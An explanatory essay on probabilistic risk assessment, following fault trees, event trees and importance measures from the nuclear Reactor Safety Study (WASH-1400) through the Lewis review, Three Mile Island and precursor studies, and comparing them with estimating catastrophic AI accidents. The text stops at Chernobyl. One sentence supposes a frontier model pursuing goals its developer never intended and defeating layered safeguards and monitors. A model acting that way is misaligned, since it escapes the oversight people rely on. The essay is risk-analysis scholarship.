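# Estimating Unprecedented Accidents from Component Failure Data, from WASH-1400 to AI

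## Why an accident with no history is hard to put a number on

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for listing the ways an accident can happen and computing how often to expect each one and how much harm it would do. Nuclear engineers in the United States developed it to estimate the probability that a reactor's fuel would melt, which had not yet happened at any commercial power reactor. The first full example was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually cited by its document number, WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team, which worked up from failures of pumps, valves and power supplies to the failure of a whole plant. Some researchers now want similar numbers for catastrophic accidents with artificial intelligence (AI), where the record is also sparse.

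"No history" is a slight exaggeration even for reactors. The table of major accidents in Bodanski (2004) has five entries from the 1950s and 1960s. Two were at experimental reactors, one at a small army test reactor, one at a British plutonium plant and one at a demonstration breeder reactor in the United States. None was at a large commercial plant of the kind utilities were ordering by the late 1960s. An analyst's estimate depends on whether these accidents are counted, and the table doesn't provide enough information to decide that.

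### Three ways to estimate a frequency

The simplest way to estimate how often something goes wrong is to divide the number of past losses by the exposure, meaning the hours, years or journeys over which they occurred. Motor insurers do this. In 1957 American insurers had to price liability cover for the first large power reactors without any loss statistics to put into their usual formulas (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). They charged more than they did for familiar industrial risks ($130,000 a year for the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, $250,000 for Dresden in Illinois) and promised to refund a large part of the premiums after ten years if there were no sizable claims and the technology looked safer.

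Another way, used in PRA, is to break the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, and then combine their rates. The remaining option is to ask people who know the technology for their judgement, which is inexpensive and produces a number as long as someone is willing to give one.

### What a clean record can show

For any technology, the length of an accident-free record limits how low an accident rate the record can establish. If accidents occur at random at a steady rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The highest rate that fits a clean record reasonably well can be taken as the one that makes this chance 5%. At that rate λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound after n years without an accident is about 3/n per year.

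If reactors have run for 300 reactor-years without a meltdown (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the bound is 3/300, or 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The true rate may be far lower, even one in a million, but 300 reactor-years is too little data to show it. Even a rate of 1 in 200 would produce no meltdowns over that period more than a fifth of the time.

The bound falls only as fast as experience accumulates, and the rates that matter for catastrophes are very low. Around 1970 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, settled on an informal goal of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, for a major accident, and less than a tenth of that for any single type of accident. If the goal means one in a million per reactor-year, supporting it by counting would take three million reactor-years without a major accident, or 3,000 years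 of running 1,000 reactors. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls such goals unverifiable. He is the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work.

Component failure data offer a way around this difficulty. In a hypothetical plant, one disturbance a year calls on two safety systems. Either system can prevent an accident on its own, and each fails once in a thousand demands. If the two fail independently, the accident should happen once in a million years. Nobody could observe that rate directly, but about 3,000 tests of each system without a failure would put an upper limit of one in a thousand on its failure probability, and a few plants together can run that many tests in a reasonable time. Most of PRA's appeal is that it can use thousands of tests in place of millions of years of observation. However,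 the resulting estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the systems fail independently.

### A reactor and an AI system

A power reactor splits uranium atoms inside metal-clad fuel rods and uses the heat to make steam. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds (a scram), but the fragments of the split atoms keep giving off heat as they decay, so water has to cover the fuel long after shutdown. If it doesn't, the rods heat up until they melt and release their radioactive contents into the steel vessel around the core. The molten fuel may then get through the vessel, and perhaps through the containment building, the gastight shell that is the last barrier before the public. CCNR's *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, a page from a Canadian campaign group, repeats WASH-1400's division of the routes to a meltdown into two broad types. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks,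 the water escapes and the emergency pumps fail to replace it. In a transient, a disturbance such as a loss of outside power requires shutdown and cooling, and one or the other fails.

A frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, is also an assembly of parts. Its central part is the model, a very large neural network whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written design. Developers add filters that screen users' requests and the model's outputs, and they connect the model to tools so that it can search the web, run code or send messages. Monitors, which are often other models, check for dangerous behaviour. People approve sensitive actions, investigate alerts and can shut the system down. The system runs on chips, networks and power supplies. A severe accident might begin with a user who wants help making a weapon, or with a model that pursues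 something its developer never intended. Either way, several safeguards would probably have to fail as well.

Developers have had many smaller incidents with AI systems, but nothing yet on the scale of a reactor disaster. The systems are only a few years old, and their operating time cannot be summed the way reactor-years can, because developers keep replacing the model. Suppose a model stays in service for six months without a catastrophe and its successor is different enough to count as a new unit. The 3/n bound for the old model is then 3 divided by half a year, or six catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful. Counting requests instead of months does not help. If the model handled a billion requests in those six months, the bound is three catastrophes per billion requests, which is still six a year.

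### Attempts at a reactor probability before 1972

The effort to put a number on the chance of a reactor disaster began at Hanford, in Washington State, where the government's reactors made plutonium for weapons. The AEC's Reactor Safeguards Committee, under the physicist Edward Teller, wanted empty land around every reactor, extending a distance in miles equal to 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt Hanford reactor therefore needed five miles. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reproduces a map on which the resulting circles extend beyond the edge of the reservation. The country still wanted the plutonium, so the committee wanted some reassurance other than distance. In 1950, according to Wellock, it noted that proof of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would dispel its concerns.

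General Electric ran Hanford for the government, and in 1953 its statistics director there proposed a way to supply the proof. His memorandum, "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster", described a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts could study each link separately and then combine the results. WASH-1400 used recognizably the same idea two decades later, but the Hanford proposal lasted eight months. Bartel gives three reasons: the company's staff could not imagine all the possible paths to failure, their failure data were in a form that did not suit the statistics, and neither the statisticians nor the reactor engineers knew the other's field. General Electric went on collecting data on components, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not managed to build a complete failure model.

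Congress prompted the next attempt while considering a law under which the government would cover reactor accidents beyond the limits of private insurance. It wanted to know how bad such an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the analysis for the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), or WASH-740. The researchers could at least calculate the consequences. In the worst case they considered, half of the radioactive fission products in the core escaped into the air, causing up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

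The researchers considered all three ways of estimating the probability of an accident and got little from any of them, as Mazuzan and Walker describe in detail. Reactors had run since 1942 with a "remarkable safety record", but the record was too short to support a statistical estimate, and the researchers added that years without accidents might breed complacency. They could not combine separate factors either, because they had no dependable values for them. They could list what made a reactor safer (a pressure vessel, a containment building, a tendency in most designs for the reaction to slow as the core heats up) and what made it more dangerous (high pressures, metals that might react explosively with water, the unknown effect of decades of radiation on materials).

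That left the experts, and some of them refused. One group held that such a calculation was impossible in principle. Others feared that a number would convey more confidence than their knowledge deserved. The few who did answer gave these ranges, per reactor per year:

| Accident | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Major core damage, nothing released from the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
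| Release from the vessel, held by the containment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Major release outside the containment | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The answers for the accident that mattered most to the public differed by a factor of ten thousand. The researchers warned that the figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact", but used them anyway. They took the most pessimistic estimate for the worst accident and assumed 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, which gave about three expected deaths a year in the whole country. They set each person's resulting chance of dying, one in fifty million, beside the one in five thousand chance of dying in a car accident. Printing the two together made them look like the same kind of number, although the car figure came from counting deaths and the reactor figure came from a handful of people's feelings about an event none of them had seen.

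WASH-740 became a favourite of opponents of nuclear power, and in 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would improve the results. Instead, the estimated consequences were worse, because reactors had grown and held more fission products. The AEC then hired Planning Research Corporation, a Californian firm, to estimate the probability of such accidents. Wellock reports that the firm produced two estimates. One, based on the limited operating data, put the rate of major accidents at one per 500 reactor-years at most. Because the record was clean but short, this figure was only a ceiling, and it reflected how little reactors had run more than how safe they were. It also allowed for two major accidents a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors, so it could not reassure anyone.

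The firm's second estimate combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. At the pessimistic end, a reactor would have one accident every hundred million years on average. At the optimistic end, the average wait would be about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Across the firm's estimates, the highest and lowest figures differ by more than thirteen orders of magnitude. According to Bartel, the AEC came to attribute the large error to accidents in which one cause disables several parts at once. The AEC did not publish the update.

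A dispute that began in 1969 shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, asked how often a reactor would suffer a transient and then fail to scram. Transients happened about once a year at each plant, and he estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in a thousand demands. Multiplying the two gives one such event a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. General Electric's figure was 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 400 billion times lower than Epler's failure rate. Wellock writes that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the rate between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Epler had allowed for a fire or a manufacturing defect that would disable the redundant parts together, and a defect of that sort had already disabled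 the scram relays at a West German reactor. General Electric could probably have reached its figure only by multiplying the failure probabilities of individual parts as if nothing could disable them together.

### The argument from parts

Hanauer, who would recruit Rasmussen in 1972, had doubts that went beyond one company's arithmetic. He did not think the available techniques gave adequate assurance that analysts had considered every way of failing, that their models matched the failures that would really occur, or that they had enough data on failure rates. Spelled out a little further, his doubts become a list of what has to be true before anyone can compute the frequency of an unseen accident from the failures of its parts. The list applies to an AI system as much as to a reactor:

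1. Analysts can list the accident sequences, and the list omits none large enough to change the total.
2. Each part has a definite way of failing, and somebody has counted both the failures and the hours or demands over which they occurred.
3. Counts from one set of units transfer to the unit in question, which may be newer, larger or differently built.
4. Analysts can quantify the dependence between failures, so that they do not multiply probabilities that belong together.
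5. The rates hold in use, including under the stress of a real accident or a deliberate attack, and not only in tests.
6. The frequency of initiating events is known, an initiating event being the disturbance that starts a possible accident, such as a loss of outside power or an attempt at misuse.

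## Fault trees, event trees and how WASH-1400 used them

If all six conditions hold, an analyst can compute the frequency of an accident with two kinds of diagram. An event tree shows what might follow a disturbance, and a fault tree shows how a single safety system might fail. According to lecture slides by Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault trees in 1962 to check the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, and Boeing then improved them. Rasmussen's team planned to do the whole reactor study with fault trees, but they worked poorly for accidents in which several safety systems affect one another. The team therefore borrowed the decision trees that businesses used to lay out the possible results of a choice, and renamed them event trees.

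### The event tree

The analyst picks an initiating event, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and lists the safety systems that could change what happens next, in the order they come into play. The event tree forks at each system, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the published form of WASH-1400, includes a simplified event tree for a large pipe break. It has four forks after the break: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactive material from the air inside the containment, and the containment itself. Four forks make 2⁴ = 16 sequences, but many are impossible. Without electric power none of the other systems can run, so the tree needs no forks after a power failure. If the core cooling fails, the core melts and eventually breaches the containment,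 so the tree needs no containment fork after a cooling failure, which leaves seven sequences.

The frequency of a sequence is

F = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where f is the frequency of the initiating event and each p is the probability that a system fails, given everything that has already happened in that sequence. The same pump can therefore have one failure probability when the grid is working and a higher one when it is not. Strictly, each system that works adds a factor of 1 − p, but analysts usually round this to 1 when p is below 0.1.

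Real systems can also work partially, but Rasmussen's team counted doubtful cases as failures and assumed that a core melted either completely or not at all, because they could not reliably calculate anything in between. This made their estimates somewhat pessimistic, though they reviewed the sequences that contributed most and tried to remove the excess pessimism.

### The fault tree

The event tree needs a failure probability for each system, and whole systems seldom fail often enough to supply one. The analyst therefore takes the system's failure as a "top event" and works back to whatever could have caused it, then to the causes of those causes, and stops at failures that somebody has counted. Two kinds of gate connect the levels. An AND gate means that all the failures below it have to occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For two failures A and B:

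- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is P(A) × P(B) if they are independent
- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

When both probabilities are small, analysts use the rare-event approximation, which drops the last term of the OR formula because it is tiny. In the NRC study's example, the safety systems need alternating current to drive them and direct current for the controls that switch the alternating current on. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, the approximation gives 0.002 for the loss of power, while the exact answer for independent failures is 0.001999. The approximation can only overestimate, and its error grows with the probabilities. For two independent failures at 0.3 each, it gives 0.6 instead of 0.51.

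Multiplying and adding probabilities gate by gate can give the wrong probability for the top event when the same part appears in two places on the tree. Suppose two pumps, A and B, draw water through a single valve, V. The flow stops if (A or V) fails and (B or V) fails. Expanding this expression gives four combinations: A with B, A with V, V with B, and V alone. A with V and V with B are redundant, since V failing is enough to stop the flow. The other two, {V} and {A, B}, are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic failures that cause the top event.

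Suppose each pump fails once in a hundred demands and the valve once in a thousand. The cut sets give 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011. Calculating each pump line's failure probability separately and multiplying the results would give 0.011 × 0.011, or about 0.00012, which is about a ninth of the correct value. Real systems have far more parts, so a computer does the reduction.

Rasmussen's team conceded that two analysts would probably draw different trees for the same system, although both trees could be correct and give the same probability.

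To get the figure for a whole plant, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in the same outcome. For damage to the core:

core damage frequency ≈ Σ f × (product of the failure probabilities in the cut set)

with one term for each initiating event and each cut set that leads from it to core damage. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a short public guide, calls this a Level 1 assessment. Level 2 goes on to estimate how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the harm to people and property. Each level is less precise than the one before. WASH-1400 covered all three.

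### An example with two diesel generators

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A plant loses outside power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails to start 0.03 of the time. If neither starts, the operators have a limited time before the core overheats, and in 0.1 of cases outside power does not return soon enough. If the diesels fail independently, they both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, and the tree has three outcomes:

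| Outcome | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one diesel starts | 0.1 × 0.9991 | 0.09991 |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.9 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both fail, and power returns too late | 0.1 × 0.0009 × 0.1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |

The plant would suffer core damage this way about once in 110,000 years. This estimate assumes that the diesels fail independently, which may not be true of identical machines in one building.

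One of the main sequences in WASH-1400 has nearly the same structure. The plant loses outside power 0.2 times a year. The auxiliary feedwater system, which should then carry away the heat, fails with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability that power stays off for more than about an hour is 0.2. Multiplying these figures gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ core melts a year. With outside power available, the feedwater system would fail with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵. It is more likely to fail during an outage largely because its electric pumps then rely on diesel generators, one of which the plant shared with the reactor next door.

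The NRC calculation then continues past core melt. In about half of these cases, power returns within three hours, early enough to run the equipment that protects the containment. The other half occur about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. In about 60% of those, the pressure bursts the containment, so this route leads to a large release about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

None of these inputs is known exactly, so Rasmussen's team gave each failure rate a log-normal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be three times the central estimate as a third of it. For most components, the range extended a factor of three or ten above and below the central estimate. For a few, it extended a factor of thirty.

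Analysts use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate the uncertainty in the accident frequency. A computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result is the median, and the range that leaves out the lowest and highest 5% is the 90% interval. Combining the worst values of every input would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

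In the diesel example, suppose the 90% interval for each of the four inputs runs from a third of its central value to three times it. If all four inputs were at the top of their intervals, the central estimate of the result would be 81 times too low. When the computer draws the inputs separately, the 90% interval for the result is a factor of 9 either side of the central estimate, from 10⁻⁶ to about 8 × 10⁻⁵. But the 0.03 for both diesels comes from the same estimate, so if it is wrong for one, it is probably wrong for the other. Using one draw for both widens the factor to about 15.

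The release frequencies in WASH-1400 are medians, but calculating the expected number of accidents requires the mean. A log-normal distribution has a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean above the median. With a factor of 9, the mean is about 2.4 times the median.

### Why the AEC commissioned WASH-1400

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, who had objected to nuclear weapons tests in the Aleutian Islands, asked the AEC for its unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC did not want to release it but could not easily refuse a senator. According to Bartel, the agency promised a new study instead. In 1972 Saul Levine, an AEC official on loan to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, suggested that the committee ask for a study of both the consequences and probabilities of accidents. The committee's interest gave the AEC a reason to work on a much larger scale than before.

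When Hanauer recruited him, Rasmussen warned that gaps in the data might make the results very inaccurate. Hanauer noted that they might have to learn by trying. In written objectives dated August 1972, the AEC asked the team to "try to reach some meaningful conclusions" and to say where it could not be precise.

The work took three years, sixty people and about $4 million. Levine became staff director. The NRC report describes the team as independent of the AEC's operating and regulatory staff, but about ten members were AEC employees and the team did most of the work at AEC headquarters. Boeing provided fault tree analysts, and national laboratories and other contractors supplied much of the rest.

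The report credits its methods to the Defense Department and NASA, although NASA had lost faith in them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. Discouraged, the agency relied on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Opponents of nuclear power cited NASA's retreat as evidence against the reactor estimates.

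The AEC published a draft in August 1974 and received about 1,800 pages of comments from some 90 organisations and individuals. The NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) lists the changes that followed. The core-melt estimate fell only slightly, from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The estimated average number of later cancer deaths rose about sevenfold, mostly because the draft had used the wrong figure for how quickly radioactive caesium weathers away.

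### Two plants and a hundred

The team studied two plants in detail. Surry 1, in Virginia, is a pressurized water reactor, which keeps the water in its core under enough pressure to prevent boiling and uses that water's heat to make steam in a separate circuit. Peach Bottom 2, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the core itself. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start up.

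For each plant, the team estimated how often the core would melt and how much radioactive material would escape. It then combined the releases with weather records from six typical sites and census data for the areas around 68 sites, giving 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. To get a national figure, it took a weighted average of the results for the two plants and multiplied by 100, the number of reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

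This assumes that the other 98 plants were, on average, no more dangerous than these two. The team argued that newer plants would probably be safer, since the AEC had tightened its design rules after 1966, when work on both designs began. It still recommended more work on how far the results applied elsewhere, and advised against extending them beyond 100 reactors or more than five to ten years ahead. It left sabotage out of the calculation because it had found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

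### The results

The NRC main report puts the probability of a core melt at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for Surry and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for Peach Bottom. The average is given as 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. For 100 reactors, the average means one chance in 200 of a core melt each year. The chapter that states the upper bound gives no lower bound for the total, but it does give 90% intervals for separate classes of release. The most frequent class of core-melt release at Peach Bottom has a median of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and an interval from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵.

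This estimate was about fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that people in the field had often quoted. But the team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. It put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people soon afterwards at one in three million per reactor-year, and the chance of its worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, at one in a billion. The executive summary compared these risks with those of air crashes and meteorites, and an official review later criticised that presentation.

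The team also checked its estimate against experience. Commercial and military power reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public, and the team took this to suggest a rate below one in 1,000 per reactor-year. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5 in 1,000, thirty times the team's estimate, so the evidence for the lower number came almost entirely from the trees and the component data.

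More surprising was which accidents made up the total. Regulators had required designers to plan for a set of severe but credible events, and the most prominent of these was a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes. At Surry the team found this:

| Size of the hole | Breaks per reactor-year | Resulting core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Over 6 inches | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
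| ½ to 2 inches | 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The emergency cooling failed in roughly 2 or 3% of cases, whatever the size of the break. The smallest breaks were ten times as common as the largest, so they caused far more of the meltdowns. The large break that designers had feared accounted for about a twentieth of the plant's meltdowns.

At Peach Bottom, nearly all the risk came from transients, and pipe breaks of any size added little. The team expected about ten transients a year, including routine shutdowns. After each, the systems that remove the remaining heat would fail with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ core melts a year. Failure to quickly stop the chain reaction added another 10⁻⁵. This second rate is about a hundredth of what Epler's numbers had implied for such failures, and far above what General Electric's figure implied. The two plants' risks came from such different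 accidents that it is hard to be confident they could represent a hundred plants.

Operator and maintenance errors were important in about half of the systems the team analysed. After a pipe break at Surry, for example, the emergency pumps first inject stored water, and the operators must then realign the system to recirculate the spilled water. The chance that they would do this incorrectly accounted for most of the estimated probability that recirculation would fail.

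### Ranking the parts

A utility that wants to make its plant safer needs to know which parts to improve, and it can often find out from a PRA even if it doubts the total. Analysts do this with importance measures. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined several for the NRC. According to a letter from the agency's safety advisers, the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, two are in common use:

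- Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one cut set containing the part occurs, divided by the probability of the top event, as PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance Measure*, a software company's help page, defines it. It is roughly the share of the risk that would disappear if the part never failed.
- Risk achievement worth is the total risk with the part assumed to have failed, divided by the normal total.

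In a second hypothetical accident at the plant in the diesel example, a small leak occurs once in a thousand years, and the emergency pumps that should replace the water fail once in a hundred demands. This adds 10⁻⁵ core melts a year, bringing the plant's total to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵.

| | One diesel generator | Emergency pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Risk achievement worth | 16 | 53 |

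An owner can use the first measure to decide what to improve and the second to identify what must not be allowed to deteriorate. The second can be very high for a part that hardly ever fails and so contributes almost nothing to the present total.

WASH-1400 had already produced a practical result of this kind. At Surry, two valves in series kept the reactor's high-pressure water out of pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. If both valves failed, the pipes would burst outside the containment, giving radioactive material a direct way out. This accident, estimated at 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, accounted for only about 7% of core melts but was the largest contributor to the most serious releases. The first valve could fail without anyone noticing, and the team calculated that testing the valves separately every month would make the accident about twenty times less likely. A plant manager could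 see that the tests were worthwhile without trusting the estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 1975 Levine similarly applied the results to the regulations and, as Bartel reports, found some too strict and others too weak.

Rankings can stay the same despite quite large errors in the total. If both initiating events in the example are really ten times as frequent as the analyst thinks, the total is ten times too low but neither measure changes. If the analyst has instead missed an accident sequence that has a frequency of 10⁻⁴ and involves neither the diesels nor the pumps, the total is more than six times too low. Adding that sequence lowers both Fussell-Vesely figures to about 0.08, but the pumps' figure is still slightly higher.

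Uneven errors are more damaging. If the leak alone is ten times as frequent as the analyst thinks, the pumps account for 92% of the risk and each diesel for 8%. An owner who had split the maintenance budget evenly between the pumps and the diesels would have spent too much on the diesels.

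## Accident sequences nobody listed, and how the estimates compared with later accidents

Completeness, the first of the six conditions, means that no large accident sequence is missing from the list. It is a separate matter from the accuracy of the numbers. An analyst might know the failure rate of every pump to within a few per cent and still get the wrong total, because the accident that matters is not in the trees:

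F(total) = F(listed) + F(omitted)

Better component data improve only the first term, and the 90% intervals from Monte Carlo sampling cover only the first term.

The same omission causes a larger proportional error in a low estimate than in a high one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the analysts have missed a sequence that would melt the core once in 10,000 years. That adds 10⁻⁶ a year to the expected frequency of core melt, which would raise a total of 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the listed sequences by only 2% but triple a total of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

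Analysts leave out some accidents deliberately, as Rasmussen's team did with sabotage, and others because nobody thought of them. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by NRC staff, puts both kinds of omission under "completeness uncertainty" and notes that analysts typically do not quantify it. An accident of the second kind happened in March 1975, a few months before WASH-1400 came out. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled much of the emergency cooling, and the operators had to improvise to keep the core covered.

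### The Lewis review

Critics attacked WASH-1400 as soon as it appeared, and Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC about the executive summary in particular. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a panel of seven under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The panel included past critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found WASH-1400's method sound but much of its execution poor. They could not tell whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated". WASH-1400 claimed to be right to within about a factor of five, which the panel thought was too small, though it declined to suggest another figure. It blamed thin data, poor treatment of failures with a shared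 cause, and statistical methods that it called wrong in places. Some of the mistakes overstated the risk. To smooth out sharp differences between classes of release, Rasmussen's team had added to each class 10% of the probability of its neighbours, and for the rarest classes this addition was larger than the original figure. The panel remarked that there would have been an outcry if the procedure had lowered the estimated risk.

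The panel held that no set of trees can be mathematically complete, but that analysts need to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to risk. It counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

The members disagreed about whether WASH-1400 met that standard. Some argued from the operating record of American plants, which had run for several hundred reactor-years. That record could support an upper limit on the core-melt rate that was less than a hundred times the study's estimate. Serious accidents usually have more frequent, milder forerunners, so if the team had missed a large class of accidents, some forerunners should already have appeared. None had, except possibly Browns Ferry. These members concluded that unlisted sequences might raise the total by a small factor, but not by a factor of ten. Others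 had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up.

Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, dissented in two footnotes. He doubted that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant and become highly confident that the probability of a core melt, summed over known and unknown sequences, was well below the limit set by experience. He did not dispute the logic of the trees. His colleagues' argument also works only for accidents that give some warning. A very large earthquake or flood can defeat several safeguards at once, even if no earlier one defeated any of them.

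The panel advised that where data were inadequate, the NRC should use the trees to map accident sequences and state the limits of knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". It also wanted the agency to use PRA more, and faster, to decide what to inspect and research. The panel complained that the NRC's priorities did not yet reflect WASH-1400's findings about which accidents mattered most.

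The nuclear industry thought the panel had been too harsh. EPRI, the utilities' research institute, replied that WASH-1400's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be more than four times too low. But it agreed with the panel's firmest conclusion, that the error bars were too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

In January 1979 the NRC issued a policy statement withdrawing "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It said that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA. Stephen Lewis (1979), a lawyer for the agency's staff and not the panel's chairman, later circulated the statement to an appeal board. The practical consequences were small on paper. A staff survey of decisions that had relied on WASH-1400 found only three that needed another look. But in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*,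 a blog post that shares its title with the original report, Wellock quotes a senior official who remembered "a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island and the near misses

Two months later, in March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the feedwater that removed its heat. A relief valve opened and stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radioactive material reached the public.

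WASH-1400 had named small losses of coolant and operator error as leading causes of meltdowns, and Wellock credits this with rescuing probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) after the Three Mile Island accident. Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of PRA. WASH-1400's prediction that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant also looked right.

WASH-1400 estimated an average core melt frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. If American plants had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, that average implies a one in 40 chance of a core melt by then, while the study's upper bound implies one in seven. A single accident cannot settle which estimate is more accurate, but this one is easier to reconcile with the upper bound.

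Near misses offered more data. The Lewis panel had asked the NRC to analyse possible forerunners as they appeared, and Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, did this for the years 1969 to 1979. Lochbaum (2017), in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, gives the numbers. From 19,400 reports filed by plant owners, the analysts chose 529 for detailed review, identified 169 precursors and judged 52 of them significant. For each one they took the failures that had really happened as given and used event trees to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. Adding up these chances gives a frequency:

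core damage frequency ≈ Σ P(core damage given event i) ÷ reactor-years

Three Mile Island counts as 1 in the sum, and each near miss counts as a fraction. The NRC reported a result between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's average. Most of the result came from Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and an incident at Rancho Seco in California, where the operators lost many of their instruments.

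The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations objected that the figure was thirty times too high, according to an NRC memorandum of October 1983. Dividing it by thirty gives roughly 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, close to the WASH-1400 estimate. The two sides agreed about what had happened at the plants but disagreed about how close each event had come to a meltdown. For Browns Ferry, the industry's figure was less than a hundredth of the NRC's. A follow-up by Oak Ridge National Laboratory found a lower average frequency for 1980 and 1981, partly because fewer disturbances had occurred and fewer safety functions had failed.

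This gap between the industry's risk figures and the NRC's has narrowed about sixfold but is still wide. Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, argues that it has hardly closed, because the industry's figures averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten most serious precursors and 12.7% for ten serious violations since 2000. But the first average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the chance of core damage at 100% because it had occurred. The other nine precursors average about 2%. Although the two sides assessed the same events with similar models, the industry's figure was not higher than the NRC's in any of the cases Lochbaum compares.

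### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the count

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was a Soviet type that WASH-1400 had not covered. The operators had switched off several protections for a test, and at low power the design could speed up the chain reaction where most Western designs would slow it. WASH-1400 drew its trees for Surry and Peach Bottom, so nobody could expect them to include that sequence.

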